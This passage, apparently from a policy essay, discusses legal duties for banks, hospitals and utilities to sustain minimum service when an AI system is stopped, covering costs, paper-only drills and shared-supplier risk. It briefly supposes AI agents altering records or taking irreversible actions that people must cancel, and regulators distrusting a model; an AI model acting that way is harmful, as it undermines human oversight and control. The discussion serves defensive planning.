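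Shelby also recommends building software so that the firm can replace one supplier's model with another's. If this cut the bank's switching time from ten days to one, the AI would become substitutable, and the bank could stay within its two-day limit with far fewer extra reviewers. This may well be the better investment for an ordinary outage, but it would not help if the bank had reason to distrust both models.

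### A duty to maintain a minimum service

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services when an AI stops. They would have to maintain a defined minimum, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or supplying water, but not their normal performance. Each sector would have its own rules because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The authority that supervises AI would need a similar plan so that it could work without a system it might order others to stop.

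The bank's plan shows why a minimum service is much more practical than full service. At the speed measured in the drill, 80 reviewers could protect customers from the larger frauds, while checking everything would take 267 reviewers.

The proposal would extend continuity duties well beyond finance and cover AI explicitly. Regulators would set the minimum level of service, whereas British firms set their own tolerances. But regulators would also have to specify how long that minimum must last, because a three-day fallback would not have been enough for Ascension.

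Perez adds two safeguards that would make a fallback easier to use. Institutions would keep copies of essential records offline, where an AI agent cannot change them. The law could also require a delay before some actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before it settles, so that people have time to cancel what the AI has just done.

### Idle staff, paper drills and shared suppliers

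The most obvious objection to such a duty is that it requires paying people to wait for something that may never happen. Hiring 40 more reviewers at $80,000 each would cost the bank $3.2 million a year. It could instead train 40 people who have other jobs and have them practice one day a month. The practice would cost $192,000 a year at $400 per person per day. During a stop, though, their usual work would suffer, and a clinic with three employees has no other department to borrow staff from.

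A bank that voluntarily keeps a reserve has higher costs than a competitor that does not, and may lose business to it as long as nothing goes wrong. A legal requirement removes this disadvantage by applying to every bank. Croy's objection still applies to the industry as a whole, since all the banks could be paying for protection against a rare event. That is a good reason to keep the required minimum low and to limit the duty to services that people urgently need.

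Organizations might also comply only on paper. Managers can hold a scenario test in a meeting room, agree that the reviewers would take over, and file the minutes. At the bank, such a meeting would probably have used the figure of 60 payments a day, because nobody would have noticed how much the reviewers relied on the summary tool. A regulator could require firms to report how many cases their staff completed without AI, how many people it took and how many mistakes they made. Firms would still prefer to run the test on a quiet day with their best employees, so the regulator might have to choose the date.

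Fallbacks that share a supplier are harder to deal with. A second product may use the first supplier's model under another name, or run in the same data centers. A firm can ask about this, but it cannot easily find out what other firms are planning. Suppose one AI supplier serves 60% of a country's banks and a second serves the other 40%, and each group has named the other's supplier as its fallback. If the first supplier stops, the second immediately needs two and a half times its usual capacity, so the banks' plans cannot all work at the same time, even though each is reasonable on its own.

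As Shelby points out, only someone who can see the whole sector can find this problem. Britain addresses it by letting the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among them. Regulators could then require these suppliers to become more reliable, which would reduce accidental outages. But if regulators came to believe a shared model was itself dangerous, they would have to weigh that danger against the harm of interrupting every bank that used it.
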